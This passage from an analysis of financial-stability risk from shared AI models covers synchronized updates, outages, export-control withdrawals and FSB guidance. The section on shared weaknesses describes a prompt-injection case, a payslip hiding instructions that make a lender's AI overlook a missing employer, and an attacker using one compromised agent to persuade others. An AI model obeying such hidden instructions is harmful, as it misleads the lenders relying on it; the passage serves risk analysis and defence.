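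Even if the correction is right, it may cause trouble when every insurer makes it at once. Homeowners can switch if one of a town's twenty insurers leaves, but if all twenty leave after the same update, some owners will have no cover. Buyers may also be unable to get a mortgage, because lenders normally require insurance on the house. With separate models, the insurers would probably have reached the same conclusion at different times, giving the town longer to adjust.

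The FSB warns that suppliers may replace the model behind a product without giving customers adequate notice, and that going back to the old version can be difficult or impossible. Some international banks now check suppliers' release notes for new AI features and use contracts that require suppliers to give notice.

A supplier can reduce the risk by letting customers stay on a fixed version. A bank can then test the new version on its old cases, see which decisions change, and switch when it is ready. But if the supplier retires the old version on a single date, all its customers have to switch by then, and many will probably wait until shortly before. Staggered retirement dates would spread the change out, though any known fault in the old version would stay in use for longer.

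The damage such a change would do is uncertain because institutions use a model in different ways. The insurance paper sensibly proposes testing this by running the same insurers, properties and storms once with a shared model and once with separately trained models. Any extra similarity in the shared model's results would be the effect of sharing. The best real example is still Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, whose 2017 update also altered what Freddie Mac bought.

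### When the model is no longer available

Suppose a lender's AI model reads the documents for 2,000 applications a day, and a trained employee can read the documents for 20. If the model stops working, the lender needs 100 such employees that morning to keep up. If the lender no longer has them, its borrowers must wait, and if most lenders use the same model, borrowers can't avoid the delay by going elsewhere.

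Government action can cause a system-wide failure, as can a technical fault. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare. Because a spare data centre does not protect against such an order, a customer needs another model that it has already tested, such as an older one the order does not cover or one from a different company.

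The FSB advises institutions that use outside AI for important work to plan for this, with either a second supplier or a way to do the work by hand. A second supplier is a more reliable backup for one bank than for many banks switching at once. If spending is a fair guide to the amount of work, losing the largest supplier to businesses, which has 40 per cent of the market, would leave the others with two-thirds more to do, and they might not have enough computing capacity. A second supplier also doesn't help if both models run on the same cloud and that cloud fails.

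Open-weight models are a better backup in this respect because a bank can run them on its own machines, and neither the developer nor a cloud company can easily switch them off. But the bank then has to own enough hardware and employ people who can run it.

A series of technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, so the series is not a clear example of joint failure. Microsoft also said that AI did not cause its outage. Organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can cause faults, but that is a different problem from losing a shared model.

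### One weakness in every copy

An attacker who finds a way to mislead a model can try it on every institution that uses the model. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the AI will read. A payslip with hidden instructions that make one lender's AI overlook a missing employer may well work on other lenders that use the same model.

Kohli tested what happens when false pessimism gets into the AI advisers' views for five days. Here, unlike in the earlier results, the size of the supplier made a great difference:

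| Advisers that receive the false signal | Largest fall in the market |
|---|---|
| Customers of one of ten equal suppliers | 0.19% |
| Customers of the largest business supplier (40% of advisers) | 0.67% |
| Customers of the largest consumer supplier (80% of advisers) | 1.05% |
| All advisers | 1.22% |

More suppliers would therefore limit the damage from an attack on one of them, but would not help if every model read the same false report. Even in that case, the remedies for the risk rules reduced the fall in the last row to 0.64 per cent.

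Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, make a more general mathematical argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They start by adapting a formula that banks use for loans to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending payments. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the chance of default, times the share of the loan it would lose, times the amount outstanding. For an agent, the equivalent is the chance of a harmful action, times its severity, times how far the harm reaches.

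Two systems with the same average failure rate can differ greatly in their risk of disaster. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, about 10 agents fail each year, and about 19 fail in the worst year out of a hundred. If all the failures come from one flaw in a shared model, none fail in 99 years out of a hundred and all 1,000 fail in the other. The average is still 10 a year. Adding more agents makes the share that fails each year more predictable only if the failures are unrelated.

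Banks hold capital to absorb losses, but capital cannot undo the leak of a million customers' records. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when the harm is irreversible, monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk. Only prevention can do that, either by removing dangerous abilities from the agents or by limiting how many institutions depend on one model. They add that a shared model attracts attackers because the potential gain grows with the number of users, while the effort needed to find a flaw may not. Each firm also spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm its failure would do to others.

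This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action in time. That is reasonable for an agent that sends payments within seconds, but not for one that must wait for a person to approve them. Nagaraj and Lee also call their numbers illustrative, so the argument gives a reason why the risk would not average out but does not establish how large it is.

Using different models may not be enough to prevent system-wide failures, by their account. If agents read one another's work and rely on it more under stress, they can start to act alike even if each uses a different model. An attacker who takes over one agent could also use it to persuade other agents in ordinary language.

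### What financial authorities are doing

At the end of August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and Governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the most immediate concern for the global financial system (Martin, 2026). He told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The main fear is that attackers will use AI against software that many firms share, which could happen even if no bank used a foundation model. In announcing the letter, the FSB (2026) also asked authorities to support the safe release of models, and asked financial institutions to make sure that their critical suppliers can recover from a failure.

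The June consultation report is about the institutions' own use of AI. It sets out 12 practices, the last of which covers outside suppliers. The report recommends that institutions list the AI suppliers they depend on, ask how those suppliers manage their own supply chains, and take part in joint exercises with them. The FSB (2026) says the practices are not an international standard and that it did not develop them for the recent risks from frontier models. The final version was due in October.

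Like American guidance on banks' models, most of this advice tells each institution to manage its own dependence, so all the institutions could name the same company as their backup. The FSB does warn that common models and data can lead to "correlated behaviours across financial institutions" and worsen market stress. Kohli lists the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and the International Organization of Securities Commissions among other bodies that have identified herding or concentration as a risk.

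Measurement of these risks lags behind the warnings about them. In early 2025 the FSB asked its members how they monitored AI, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected data on how widely firms used AI. Many asked about outside suppliers, but only a few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Some jurisdictions supervise the most critical technology suppliers directly.

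Both simulation papers suggest other things authorities could measure. Ross and colleagues want regular tests of how similarly different models behave, as well as the usual tests of individual models. Kohli proposes tracking the combined trades of all AI advisers, which platforms could report as a single total without revealing any client's data. In 240 simulated economies, an index based on that total explained 56 per cent of the variation in later market falls, while the concentration of suppliers explained none. If real markets behave similarly, an authority that only counts suppliers could miss the risk of a general sell-off, although the count would still help it judge the damage from an attack on one supplier.

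### Reasons to expect less damage

The most important reason is that people still make most of the core decisions. A model that summarises loan files for an underwriter can be wrong at a hundred banks without causing a hundred bad loans. This protection weakens with familiarity, because people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. The FSB calls it a misconception that human involvement guarantees effective oversight, and points out that nobody can follow an agent's hundreds of steps as they happen. A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's answer is a better safeguard than one who only approves it, though deciding first saves less time.

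Institutions also use the same model differently. As the insurance paper notes, insurers differ in the properties they cover and the calculations they add, so "common use alone does not establish identical decisions". These differences are a strong reason to doubt that an update or ordinary error would affect every institution in the same way, but they offer little protection when the model is unavailable.

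The Financial Stability Board (FSB) expects cheaper open-weight models to make it easier for new suppliers to enter the market and for customers to switch. It also sees large technology companies combining chips, cloud services and models in one package, which makes switching harder. If the strongest models behave more alike, as Ross and colleagues found, competition to build the strongest model could give customers more suppliers without much more variety.

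Switching foundation models is technically easier than switching mortgage software was in the 1990s, since a program can often send the same request to a different model after a small change. Most of the work is testing. The same instruction can reduce bias in one model and increase it in another, so a lender cannot assume its safeguards will still work after a switch. A bank that regularly runs some of its cases through a second model can switch quickly and with some confidence, and it also learns how often the two models disagree.
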